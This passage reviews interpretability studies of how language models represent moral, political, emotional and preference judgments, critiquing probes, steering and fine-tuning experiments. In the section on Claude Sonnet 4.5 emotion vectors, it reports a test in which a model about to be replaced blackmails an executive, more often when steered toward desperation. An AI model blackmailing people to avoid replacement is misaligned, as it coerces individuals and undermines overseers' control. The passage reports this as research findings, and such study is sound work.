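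Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas in which two categories conflict, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. About 12% of each dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane of its two categories' directions, compared with about 4% for uninvolved pairs of categories. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". The experiment cannot show this, because the probes again contrast moral text with neutral text. The model might also have reached a verdict on the nurse, and a stance direction would be a better way to test for one.

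### Axes between moral and conventional violations

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) replaced the neutral text with violations of social convention. They studied the same moral categories, except liberty, in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each category had about 200 one-sentence vignettes in which "you" see someone do something wrong. In one about care, a teenage boy laughs at an amputee on the subway. The axis for a category is the difference of means between its vignettes and about 200 vignettes in which someone breaks a social convention.

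Such an axis has bad behaviour at both ends. The kind of norm broken changes along it, so it does not run from disapproval to approval. Yu and colleagues describe their axes similarly, saying that steering along the care axis changes "how Care-coded a model's responses are".

The axes may also reflect how serious the violation is, since mocking an amputee is worse than most breaches of convention. Yu and colleagues checked the vignettes with VADER, a tool that scores sentiment mainly from individual words, and found no consistent difference between moral and conventional violations. But VADER gave the care vignettes, which describe people being cruel, a nearly neutral average of −0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, so it is a poor measure of how bad an act is. The researchers could match the two kinds of vignette for seriousness if they had human ratings of wrongness for both.

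The axes were tested on ordinary writing, using Reddit posts that people had labelled with a moral category. In the seven base models, every axis separated the labelled posts from comparison posts with an AUC above 0.55 at its best layer. This separation was only slightly better than chance, and the average AUC was just 0.66 even in the model with the clearest separation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the axes ranked the posts in the wrong order at 33% of layers before instruction tuning and 4% after.

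Neither study found the grouping that Moral Foundations Theory predicts, with care and fairness on one side and loyalty, authority and sanctity on the other. In one, care and sanctity grouped together at 10 of 16 layers in OLMo-2 1B, whereas Yu and colleagues found that both stood apart from the other categories in most of their models. How moral categories group probably depends on both the model and the text that researchers compare them with.

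Yu and colleagues also steered the models along the axes while they answered a questionnaire about moral views. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and category, there was a layer where steering raised the ratings for the matching category roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. This is weak evidence that the axes affect what a model endorses, because the test was lenient. The researchers tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest reliable increase, and small changes to a network often have nearly proportional effects. They also scored each axis only on its own category, so an axis that raised all ratings would have passed.

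A stricter test used an axis from authority violations to care violations. The researchers used a moral questionnaire to choose the layer, then measured the effect on a different questionnaire about general values such as tradition and benevolence. The ratings moved in the predicted direction in 76% of 84 cases, but the cases are not all independent because some scores are averages of others. On a single question about political ideology, the prediction held in only 4 of the 14 models.

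Liga and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a direction for the kind of norm can affect approval, even when it was not built to separate right from wrong. They subtracted the average hidden state for phrases about other norms from the average for moral phrases, including both the better and worse versions in each average. Adding the resulting direction made all 14 models more likely to call something a moral matter when asked. When prompted only for a good or bad word, the models gave less favourable verdicts of every kind. This is probably because moral phrases mention harms more often than the others do, even in their better versions, such as "stealing medicine for a dying child".

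## Political stance within one topic and across topics

A model trained to argue from the right about race also moves right on the economy, even if its training examples never mention the economy. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) reports such shifts in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a small dataset. The dataset, IdeoINST, has about 6,000 questions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer written by GPT-4. Before training a model on one topic, the researchers removed any questions that also concerned another. Even so, 1,000 right-leaning examples about race made GPT-3.5 lean strongly to the right on science.

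The models also moved in the expected direction on the Political Compass, a questionnaire with its own scoring rule, whichever topic they had trained on. They are therefore unlikely to have learned only a partisan writing style, which GPT-4 would recognise on any topic when judging their other answers.

### General and topic-specific neurons

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, examined individual neurons to look for the cause of this generalization. They used IdeoINST and four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B). These neurons are units in each layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

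For each of the six topics, they fine-tuned one copy of a model to lean left and another to lean right. They then ran both copies on the same text and compared the activity of every neuron. If R(j) and L(j) are a neuron's activity at token j in the right-leaning and left-leaning copies, its score over N tokens is

√( Σⱼ (R(j) − L(j))² / N ).

Each topic's list contains the neurons with the highest 5% of scores for that topic. A neuron is *general* if it is on all six lists. The other neurons on a topic's list are *topic-specific*.

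General neurons made up about 4.35% of all neurons and topic-specific neurons about 0.65%. These figures must add up to 5% because that was the cutoff. The main finding is that 87% of the neurons on each list were on all six lists, whereas six unrelated lists would be expected to share less than one neuron.

However, this rule would divide almost any set of overlapping lists into two groups, so finding two groups is not evidence that the model has two kinds of neuron. The term "topic-specific" is also imprecise, because a neuron on five of the six lists counts as specific to each of the five.

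The score also ignores the direction of a change, because it squares the differences. Suppose a neuron is more active in the right-leaning copy for race, but less active in the right-leaning copy for the economy. It would score highly on both topics and could count as general, although it doesn't consistently represent leaning right. The score also doesn't account for how active a neuron normally is, so very active neurons could top every list whatever the training was about.

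Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) developed the score in an earlier study, *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, to compare models before and after safety training. The neurons they found for safety overlapped heavily with those for helpfulness, but the two kinds of training required different activity from the shared neurons. Political topics could likewise share neurons without sharing a stance, which is why the direction matters. The neurons for reasoning were distinct, so the method does not find the same neurons after every kind of training.

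### What patching adds

To test whether these neurons affect what a model writes, Zhang and colleagues patched their activity from a right-leaning copy of the model into the original as it wrote its answers. Patching the general neurons moved the answers to the right on all the topics, while patching the neurons specific to one topic mainly moved the answers on that topic.

The first result is partly to be expected, because the general neurons are among those that differ most between the left-leaning and right-leaning copies. Patching them should therefore reproduce much of what fine-tuning did, including its effects on other topics. Patching the same number of random neurons would be a useful control, but Zhang and colleagues do not describe doing this. Chen, Wang and colleagues ran that control in their work on safety and found that patching random neurons had no effect.

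The second result is better evidence that the two groups do different things. But there are almost seven times as many general neurons as neurons specific to any one topic, so patching the smaller group may only reproduce a weaker version of the same fine-tuning. If fine-tuning affects its own topic most, a weaker version might visibly change only that topic. Patching an equally small sample of general neurons would test this. If that sample changed the model's stance on every topic, the difference would be due to the kind of neuron rather than the number.

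### Freezing the general neurons

If general neurons spread a stance from one topic to others, freezing them during fine-tuning should limit the spread. Zhang and colleagues froze these neurons' output weights, then trained each model on right-leaning answers about one topic. GPT-4o-mini labelled the models' answers left or right, which gave each topic a score from −1 (all left) to 1 (all right). The researchers measured cross-topic shift as the root mean square change in score from the original model on the other five topics. The table shows their results averaged over the six training topics.

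| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen | Shift remaining with general neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 62% |

Freezing the general neurons reduced the shift in all 24 combinations of model and topic. Freezing random neurons made little difference on average, except for a small increase in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper reports that freezing the general neurons reduced the shift by about 20%. For three of the models, that figure matches the fall in points on the scale, such as from 0.63 to 0.42, which is 33 to 40% of the original shift.

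Even so, 60 to 67% of the cross-topic shift remained. Some of it may still pass through the general neurons, because freezing their output weights does not fix their activity, which can still change when earlier parts of the network change.

Raising the cutoff from 5% to 25% froze many more neurons, including all those frozen before, yet the average shift in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.42 to 0.58, almost as high as with no freezing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a looser cutoff separates the two kinds of neuron less precisely. That would explain why the model might learn the topic it was fine-tuned on less well, but not why the stance spreads to other topics again, since the original general neurons are still frozen. When the general neurons are frozen, fine-tuning probably produces the same answers by changing other parts of the model, and some of those changes also affect other topics.

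### Political leaning or any effect of fine-tuning

The neurons called general might reflect a left–right stance or just whatever changes when a model is fine-tuned. Comparing left-leaning and right-leaning copies helps, because both trained on the same questions and many side effects of training should cancel out. Random differences between two training runs do not cancel out, though. A useful control would be to compute the score for two copies that both trained on left-leaning answers.

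The measure of cross-topic shift lacks this protection because it compares a right-leaning copy with the original model. Fine-tuning can change a model's political leaning even when the data are meant to be neutral. Chen, He and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B moved left after training only on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers.

A better measure would use both copies of the model, one given right-leaning training and the other left-leaning training. If their scores change by r and l respectively, then (r + l)/2 estimates the effect common to both kinds of training, and (r − l)/2 estimates the effect of the leaning.

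Two studies from 2026 found very different results on this measure. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on left-leaning or right-leaning answers to 200 economics questions. On topics such as criminal justice and the environment, left-leaning training shifted answers 0.17 to the left on average, and right-leaning training shifted them 0.19 to the right. The effect common to both kinds of training is 0.01, and the effect of the leaning is 0.18. Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely moved. This is strong evidence that political leaning itself can spread across topics.

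In Terry (2026), *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, the changes shared by two fine-tuned models were larger than the differences between them. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name sports teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states. If these preferences had carried over to politics, the southern copy should have become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. Both copies changed in similar ways, with no overall political leaning. For example, both often rated their support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0 out of 9, while the original model rated it at 5. Terry suggests that the training may have taught the models to express opinions of any kind, or made them less coherent. A study that compared only the southern copy with the original could easily have mistaken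 these changes for evidence that a political stance had spread.

Training on one topic may also change a model's views on others by giving it a character rather than a position on a left–right line. Graham and colleagues trained a model on the opinions of a classical music snob, and it moved right on race and transgender people but left on the environment. Models trained on right-leaning economics also became more likely to choose a right turn over a left one when asked about physical directions, so some of the effect seems to come from associations with the word "right".

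Even a consistent representation of left–right leaning would differ from a representation of general approval. Someone on the right in American politics typically supports strict border control and opposes gun control, so a representation of leaning must correspond to support for some policies and opposition to others. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, steered a model along an axis to make it support statements in general.

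### One partisan direction or several political ones

A left–right direction might also encode topic, because parties talk about different subjects. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18, the probe separated Republicans from Democrats with an AUC of 0.945, compared with only 0.715 for a difference of means.

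Tam then used a sparse autoencoder to look for narrower features that helped predict party. One responded to Democratic tweets about voting rights, and another to Republican tweets about subjects such as tax collection and immigration enforcement. A probe could therefore identify many authors' parties from the topics they discuss, without detecting whether they support or oppose them. Testing the probe on tweets from both parties about the same bill would separate stance from topic.

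Steering along the direction can change the model's stance as well as its choice of subject. When the prompt was "Medicare for All would", steering left produced a promise of fairer healthcare and steering right produced "a nightmare for taxpayers". But when the prompt was about repealing Obamacare, the model opposed repeal in both cases, citing a Democratic senator when steered left and medical associations when steered right. Tam tested 150 prompts but does not report how often the stance reversed.

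Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, argue that a single axis confuses different political questions. They divided politics into four dimensions, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning end:

| Dimension | Left-leaning end | Right-leaning end |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
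| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

GPT-4o wrote about 10,000 statements from these positions in response to news headlines. The researchers found a separate direction for each dimension in every layer of eight models. Linear probes identified the leaning of new statements with 92 to 96% average accuracy, depending on the model.

Hu and colleagues tested whether the dimensions were disentangled by comparing the angles between their directions. In layer 8 of Llama3-8B, the directions for economic equality and civil authority had a cosine of 0.85, although the first position is left-leaning and the second right-leaning. By layer 28 the cosine was −0.17. Because the method is the same at every layer, any change with depth must come from the model, though Hu and colleagues conclude that their method gradually disentangles the concepts.

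The early overlap may not be political, because the directions in that comparison came from PCA. PCA does not necessarily find the direction that separates left from right, and it was the least accurate of the three methods tested. The later value is easier to interpret. If liberty is the opposite direction to authority, its cosine with equality is 0.17, which is consistent with a small left–right component common to both dimensions.

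The researchers also compared their probes with one trained on a single left–right axis, using statements from two political questionnaires. In Llama3-8B, the single-axis probe became less accurate on this new material, while the separate probes remained accurate. This supports measuring the dimensions separately when reading a model's political leaning, but it does not show that the model uses them independently. A direct test would be to steer along the economic direction and check whether answers about civil liberties change. Hu and colleagues show that steering with economic directions changes answers about inheritance, but do not report its effect on the other dimensions.

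A model's representation of political stance could have some components common to all topics, some shared by a few topics and some specific to one, as Ying and colleagues found for truth. That would explain both why training a model on race affects its stance on the economy and why a single axis misses differences between political questions.

### Tone and stance

Stance is easy to confuse with tone, because people often write warmly about what they support and bitterly about what they oppose. But a tweet like "It is disgraceful how the press has treated this senator" is bitter and supports the senator, so a direction that detects negative emotion would group it with attacks on the senator.

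Language models made this mistake when researchers used the word "sentiment" loosely. *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (Burnham, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3 8B on 2,390 tweets about politicians. The models labelled the tweets using separate prompts for sentiment, emotional valence and stance (support or opposition). People had already labelled each tweet for stance.

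All three models matched the human labels best when asked for stance and worst when asked for valence. When asked for sentiment, they mostly gave the same answers as for valence. Burnham estimates that a researcher who used the sentiment prompt to measure opinion would get the right label at most about two thirds of the time. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, at least, could often tell tone from stance, but they needed a prompt that made clear which one to report.

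Burnham tested only the models' answers, but the same confusion can affect probes. If every supportive text in the training data is warm and every hostile one is bitter, a probe for stance may learn only tone. To prevent this, researchers could write warm and bitter versions of arguments both for and against a tax, then check that the probe tracks the position argued rather than the tone. There is a hint that Llama 3.1 8B represents some of the tone of political writing separately from party. One of the features Tam found responds to angry, combative language, and of the 30 tweets that activated it most, 16 came from one party and 14 from the other.

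## Emotion vectors and stated preferences in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Emotions involve evaluation, since people are usually delighted by what they think is good and horrified by what they think is bad, although anger can accompany either political stance. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, without claiming that the model feels anything. They computed a direction, or emotion vector, for each of 171 emotion words, from "blissful" to "vindictive", and tested whether these vectors influence which activities the model says it prefers.

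### One hundred topics for every emotion

The researchers chose 100 topics, such as discovering that someone has cut down a tree you planted. For each pair of topic and emotion, Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories about a character feeling that emotion, without naming the emotion. This gave 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. In a happy story about the tree, it has made way for a new wing of a children's hospital. In a guilty one, a man had promised to look after a tree he planted with a friend who later died, but he never went back.

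The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged the hidden states in each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be clear. For each emotion, they averaged the results over its 1,200 stories and subtracted the mean over all 171 emotions. Every emotion's stories cover the same 100 topics, so the subtraction removes most of the topic content. They then ran the model on unemotional dialogues, found the principal components that account for half the variance in the resulting hidden states, and removed these components from every emotion vector.

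This design is good at finding what sadness over a fence has in common with sadness over a scholarship, but it cannot rule out that each also has a part specific to its topic. If sadness vectors computed from single topics had an average cosine of only 0.09 with one another, 91% of each one's squared length would be specific to its topic. An average over 100 topics would still have a cosine of about 0.95 with the shared component, by the formula for pooled directions in the first section. Each topic has 12 stories per emotion, enough to compute a rough sadness vector for that topic, and the cosines between these vectors would show how much of sadness is shared.

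The design also holds only the premise of a story constant. The events involving the tree differ between the happy and guilty versions, so an emotion vector could still represent both the emotion and events that typically cause it. One test suggests that the vectors contain little of the stories' specific content. When the researchers steered the model with them and asked "What just happened?", its tone sometimes changed, but it did not report events from the stories.

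### Changing only a number

Word matching could explain many of the vectors' responses, since frightening texts tend to contain frightening words. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts in which only a number changes, such as the amount of Tylenol a user has taken for back pain. As the dose rises to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" vector becomes less active, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026).

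A second version shows where in the network this happens. The user feels great, has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, and wants more. At the digit that differs, early layers show no systematic difference in the "terrified" reading. In later layers, the reading is higher for the larger dose, most clearly just before the reply. The model must therefore have combined the number with the drug. This is stronger evidence against word matching than the good and bad news about PhD applications, where a single word like "rejected" could produce the difference. However, a detector for medical danger would behave the same way, so this result does not separate evaluation from description.

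The first principal component of the 171 vectors accounts for 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that psychologists had asked people to rate, positions on this component correlate at 0.81 with ratings of pleasantness, or valence. The second component accounts for 15% of the variance and correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, or how intense an emotion is. Valence is the largest single difference between the emotions, but about three quarters of the variance lies outside the first component.

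### Preferences among 64 activities

Sofroniew and colleagues then asked the model which of two activities it would prefer, covering every pair of 64 activities in both orders, for 4,032 comparisons. They compared the model's scores for answering A and B and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Separately, they asked how the model would feel about each activity and measured the emotion readings on the words describing that activity.

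| Activity | Elo score | "Blissful" reading | "Hostile" reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly admit uncertainty or possible error | 2885 | 0.004 | −0.008 |
| Be trusted with something important | 2465 | 0.009 | −0.001 |
| Fact-check and correct misinformation | 2162 | 0.000 | −0.003 |
| Format data into tables and spreadsheets | 1374 | 0.008 | −0.009 |
| Work on something genuinely boring | 1159 | 0.023 | −0.024 |
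| Help defraud elderly people | 583 | −0.009 | 0.022 |
| Give instructions for a mass casualty attack | 521 | −0.019 | 0.016 |

Across all 64 activities, the "blissful" reading correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71 and the "hostile" reading at −0.74. Part of this comes from a contrast in subject matter. Sixteen of the activities belong to the categories the researchers call misaligned and unsafe, and most of these have low scores and unpleasant readings. Without them, the published figures give correlations of about 0.49 and −0.51, so the readings also correlate with preference among harmless activities, but much more weakly. For example, the model's favourite activity has a slightly below-average "blissful" reading, while boring work has one of the highest.

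To test for a causal effect, the researchers divided the activities into two halves and steered only on the words describing activities in one half. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. The 64 original scores average exactly 1,500, as they would if every point gained by one activity were lost by another. If this also held under steering, "blissful" lowered the other half's scores by an average of 212 points, widening the gap between the halves by 424. On the standard Elo scale, if the model had been evenly split between an activity from each half, it would now choose the steered activity about 92% of the time. With "hostile", it would choose the steered activity about 3% of the time.

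The researchers steered the model with 35 emotion vectors. The more strongly a vector's reading correlated with preference, the more steering with it changed preference in the same direction (r = 0.85). Readings therefore predict steering effects better here than in many of the earlier experiments. However, the 35 vectors are not independent tests, because many of them differ mainly in valence. Across the full set of emotions, the more positive Claude rated an emotion, the more positively its vector's reading correlated with preference (r = 0.76). The steering result could come largely from one valence dimension that all the vectors share to different degrees.

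Steering also risked changing which activity the model was evaluating. When the researchers asked the model to describe helping to defraud elderly people, adding the "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.3, meaning 0.3 times the length of a typical hidden state, produced "a delightful and heartwarming activity". The subject was still fraud, and only the evaluation had changed. At 0.5, the model wrote about making someone's day brighter and did not mention fraud. The preference experiment used 0.5, so some activities may have gained Elo points because the model no longer recognised them. The Elo changes at 0.3 would be better evidence that evaluation alone can change a preference.

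Steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers, although the readings correlated with preference about equally in every layer. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that attention heads in the middle layers may select an option based on the valence of the emotion vectors active on its words. These are stated preferences because the model never had to carry out the activities it picked, unlike in the task-choice experiments in the next section.

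### Whose emotion the vectors represent

The "terrified" reading is high even though the user who took 8,000 mg of Tylenol feels great. The reading therefore cannot represent the user's mood, but it fits either an assessment of the situation or preparation for an alarmed reply. Sofroniew and colleagues examined the difference with eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's. Readings at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with readings just before the reply. The later readings better predicted the emotion in the model's response, with a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.59 for the earlier ones.

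The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the text at each token. If a text describes one person as calm and another as angry, then later refers to one of them as "her", the vector for her emotion becomes more active again at that pronoun in later layers. Anthropic explains that when Claude writes a story, the vectors represent the character's emotions and may then return to representing Claude's own. Similarly, in the party stories that Tigges and colleagues used, Pythia kept two characters' attitudes separate by storing them at different tokens.

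Claude Sonnet 4.5 also represents a speaker's emotions separately from the other party's. The researchers had a model write conversations in which the human and the assistant had different emotions, then computed one set of vectors for the emotions of whoever was speaking and another for those of the other party. The two sets were nearly at right angles, but the emotions were arranged in much the same way within each, with similar emotions close together. The results were almost the same when the speakers were "Person 1" and "Person 2", so neither set is specific to the assistant. A low cosine between two evaluative directions therefore need not mean that they concern different topics, since they may represent the same range of good and bad feelings in different parties.

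Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which a speaker expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something else. The classifier identified the emotion among 15 possibilities with 39 to 83% accuracy, depending on the kind of dialogue, while guessing would be right about 7% of the time. But on ordinary documents, the passages that scored highest had little emotional content, so the classifier had probably learned peculiarities of its training data. The researchers conclude that if the model represents a character's lasting emotional state, the representation is either nonlinear or implicit in information that attention heads retrieve when needed.

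An emotion vector's reading can reflect either Claude or another character, which matters for anyone trying to find Claude's values. In one test scenario, Claude acts as an email assistant that is about to lose its access and discovers an executive's affair. The "desperate" reading rises when Claude reads the executive's plea for secrecy, and again when it reasons about its own position.

In the preference experiment, it is just as unclear whose attitude the readings represent. The "hostile" reading on a request to defraud elderly people could reflect Claude's dislike of the request, or just that fraud is a hostile act. Berg and Kaiser's experiment with the two zones gives reason for caution, because the valence they induced acted as a property of the place for any visitor. Comparing readings from before and after post-training might help distinguish the two explanations. Claude's preferences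 were mostly similar before post-training, but post-training consistently lowered its preference for misaligned and unsafe activities. The readings on those activities should also have become more negative if they represent the assistant's own attitude, but changed little if they represent the character of the act.

Claude's behaviour also depends on more than how positive the active emotion is. In a version of the email scenario in which another AI system is about to replace the assistant, an early snapshot of the model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Steering it slightly towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering it by the same amount towards "calm" lowered it to zero. But steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. A single good–bad axis could not produce this pattern, because the "happy" and "sad" vectors lie on opposite sides of it.

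### Valence in open models

Other researchers repeated the geometric part of the study in models whose weights are public. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed the original procedure as closely as possible with Gemma 2 27B before any post-training, using 205,200 new stories by Claude. The first component accounted for 26.7% of the variance and correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.72. The comparison covered only 45 emotions, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.54 to 0.85, and includes the correlation of 0.81 found in Claude.

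Training a model to be an assistant is therefore not what makes valence the leading dimension. Much of the effect does not require a network. When Hollowell applied the procedure to the fixed embeddings of the stories' tokens, the first component still correlated with pleasantness at 0.48. Happy and sad stories use different words, even when they don't name the emotion. The geometry is thus weak evidence about what a model values, and Sofroniew and colleagues treat it as a sanity check.

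Hollowell also tested the vectors on human-written and other natural text. Across 723 documents, emotions with similar vectors tended to have high readings at the same tokens, with a match of 0.907 between vector similarity and how the readings varied together. Comparing tokens only within the same document, which removes differences in topic between documents, lowered the match to 0.895. Document topic therefore explains little of how the readings vary together. But the test compares emotions with one another, so it cannot show whether the model represents fear the same way in a patent dispute as in a hospital.

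The valence axis was less stable in two smaller models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each on two sets of stories, one written by each model. In all four combinations, the first component's correlation with valence was between 0.72 and 0.83 in the best layer. In Apertus, the correlation was near zero for the first half of the network and passed 0.60 about two thirds of the way through. In Gemma, it peaked early, and with the stories by Apertus it then dropped almost to zero around layer 18 of 42 and recovered only to about 0.2.

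The overall arrangement of Gemma's emotion vectors stayed fairly similar from layer to layer, even where the correlation fell sharply, so the model probably still represented valence in those layers. Valence may have moved to the second or third component, which can happen when two components account for similar amounts of variance. Fitting a direction to the valence ratings in each layer, instead of relying on the first component, would test this.

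The valence axis also changed direction between layers. In Apertus, with its own stories, the valence directions from different layers never had a cosine above 0.49. Stories by Gemma gave cleaner directions in both models. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the choice of stories has little effect on the emotion space but does change the valence axis they recover from it. Some of the instability may be noise, since they had only nine stories per emotion instead of 1,200. In Gemma 2, Hollowell found that the arrangement of emotions and the valence correlation stayed nearly constant from layer 27 to layer 34. However, neither measure would change if all the vectors rotated together, so the direction of the valence axis might still differ between those layers. A valence direction fitted in one layer may therefore not work in another.

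### Emotion and sentiment

A positive verdict can come with a negative emotion, as when a reviewer praises a film for being terrifying. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) measured how much verdict and emotion overlap in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They computed directions for eight emotions from 7,417 labelled comments. Unlike Claude's stories, these comments do not cover the same topics for each emotion, so the directions probably still reflect some topic differences.

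A classifier given only a text's readings on the eight directions identified the sentiment of tweets with 89% accuracy in the smaller model and 91% in the larger. Classifiers that used the whole hidden state reached 92% and 93%. On film reviews, the emotion readings did less well, with 82% and 79% compared with 89% and 91%. Emotion thus seems to account for more of the sentiment in tweets than in film reviews.

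For each dataset, Khan and colleagues calculated a sentiment direction, the difference of means between positive and negative texts, and measured how much of its squared length lay within the space spanned by the emotion directions. The share was 57 to 67% for tweets and 41 to 50% for film reviews, compared with about 1% or less for random spaces of the same size. A large part of each sentiment direction therefore lies outside the emotion space and could represent non-emotional judgments, such as whether a plot makes sense, or features peculiar to each dataset.

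A single direction gave much less consistent results. The cosine between positive-minus-negative emotion and sentiment was only 0.04 to 0.23 at first, but rose to between 0.55 and 0.72 after the researchers removed the main component of neutral text. That component accounted for more than 99% of the variance in neutral text, so the original emotion direction probably ran mostly along it. As with truth probes, a dimension unrelated to the property of interest can bring an ordinary cosine close to zero.

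Khan and colleagues removed the whole emotion space from the tweets' hidden states in one layer, which reduced the models' own accuracy by 9 to 10 percentage points. It also changed the hidden states much more than removing a random space did. When they matched the size of the changes, removing the emotion space reduced accuracy by only 2.4 points more than removing a random space in the smaller model, and 1.1 points more in the larger. On film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points in both models and was not statistically significant. Radwan found larger losses after removing a valence axis from Qwen3 models, but removed it from every layer and tested a separate classifier. Even the effect on tweets may come from sentiment that the emotion directions contain. A fairer control would remove a space that overlaps equally with sentiment but is unrelated to emotion.

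## A direction that predicts which tasks a model chooses

Gilg and colleagues gave models pairs of real tasks and had them carry out whichever one they picked, whereas Claude only had to say which activities it preferred. From these choices, they derived the preference vector, a direction in the hidden states that predicts which tasks a model will choose. They describe their study as the first to use revealed preferences in this way to look for a model's values.

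### From choices to utilities

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes a prompt that begins, "You will be given two tasks. Choose one and complete it." The model names Task A or Task B, then completes that task. For the later paper, Gilg and colleagues drew 6,000 tasks from five collections: real messages to ChatGPT, short instructions, competition mathematics problems, harmful requests, and requests in which two values conflict. They tested Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B.

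The researchers summarised the choices by giving each task i a number μᵢ, its utility. The model chooses task A over task B with probability

Φ(μ_A − μ_B),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two tasks have the same utility, the model picks each half the time. If A's utility is higher by 1, the model picks A 84% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 98% of the time. The fitted utilities are the ones that make the observed choices most probable. This saves a great deal of work, because 6,000 tasks form almost 18 million pairs. In the earlier version of the study, about 15 comparisons per task were enough, and utilities from repeated runs correlated with the originals at 0.94.

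Adding 10 to every utility would leave every predicted choice the same, so the scale has no natural zero. Utilities can therefore show that the model picks fiction over spreadsheets, but not that it likes either one.

The next step was to predict each task's utility from hidden states. The researchers showed the model one task at a time, with no mention of a choice, and recorded the hidden state hᵢ at the end of the prompt. They then fitted a linear probe with weights w and a constant b by minimising

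Σᵢ (μᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, which stops the probe from fitting quirks of the training tasks. The weights w give the preference vector. The researchers fitted the probe on 5,000 tasks and tested it on another 1,000, whose utilities they measured in a separate run.

### How much the topic explains

On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.867 with Gemma's utilities and at 0.943 with Qwen's. To see how much of this came from topic, Gilg and colleagues sorted the tasks into 14 topics, such as mathematics, coding and fiction, and left each one out of training in turn. The correlations on the omitted topics fell only to 0.834 and 0.872, so the probe still accounted for about 70% of the variance in Gemma's preferences and 76% in Qwen's.

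These figures slightly overstate how well the probes generalise to new topics. The researchers pooled the predictions for all the left-out topics before calculating the correlation, so a probe could score well by predicting each topic's average, even if it ranked the tasks within a topic badly. Some topics are also closely related, such as the earlier study's separate topics for harmful requests, security and legal matters, and attempts to manipulate the model. A probe trained on two of these could learn a lot about the third from descriptive features alone.

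The earlier study's baseline was a text encoder with 22 million parameters, which predicted utilities on left-out topics with a correlation of only 0.35, compared with 0.82 for the probe on Gemma. A reader objected that such a small encoder was not a fair comparison. In the discussion below *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the author reports repeating the test with a Qwen3 embedding model, which did almost as well as a probe on Gemma's base model (0.63). Content alone therefore predicts much more than the first comparison suggested. In the later paper, the probe beat an encoder with 8 billion parameters on both models, and by a wider margin on left-out topics than on familiar ones.

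The gap between 0.63 for base Gemma and 0.82 for the chat model might arise because post-training gives a model preferences, or strengthens them. It might also arise because the researchers read the chat model at the token that opens its reply and the base model at the last token of the task. As the author conceded in the same discussion, post-training may just teach a model to gather information at the boundary between turns.

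The best evidence on topic comes from another experiment, in which Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from Gemma's hidden states, trained a new probe on what was left, removed that probe's direction too, and repeated the process. Each new probe predicted preferences on new tasks from familiar topics nearly as well as the first, but on left-out topics, prediction became much worse after the first removal. Gemma's hidden states thus contain many directions that predict preferences within known topics, but the preference information that carries over to new topics lies mostly along one. This is the mixed arrangement, in a simpler form than for truth, where Ying and colleagues removed at least 14 shared directions before only local ones remained.

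The shared direction still depends somewhat on the tasks used to find it. When the researchers left out one of the five collections and fitted everything again, the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.71 to 0.96 with the original. Leaving out the short everyday instructions changed the direction most.

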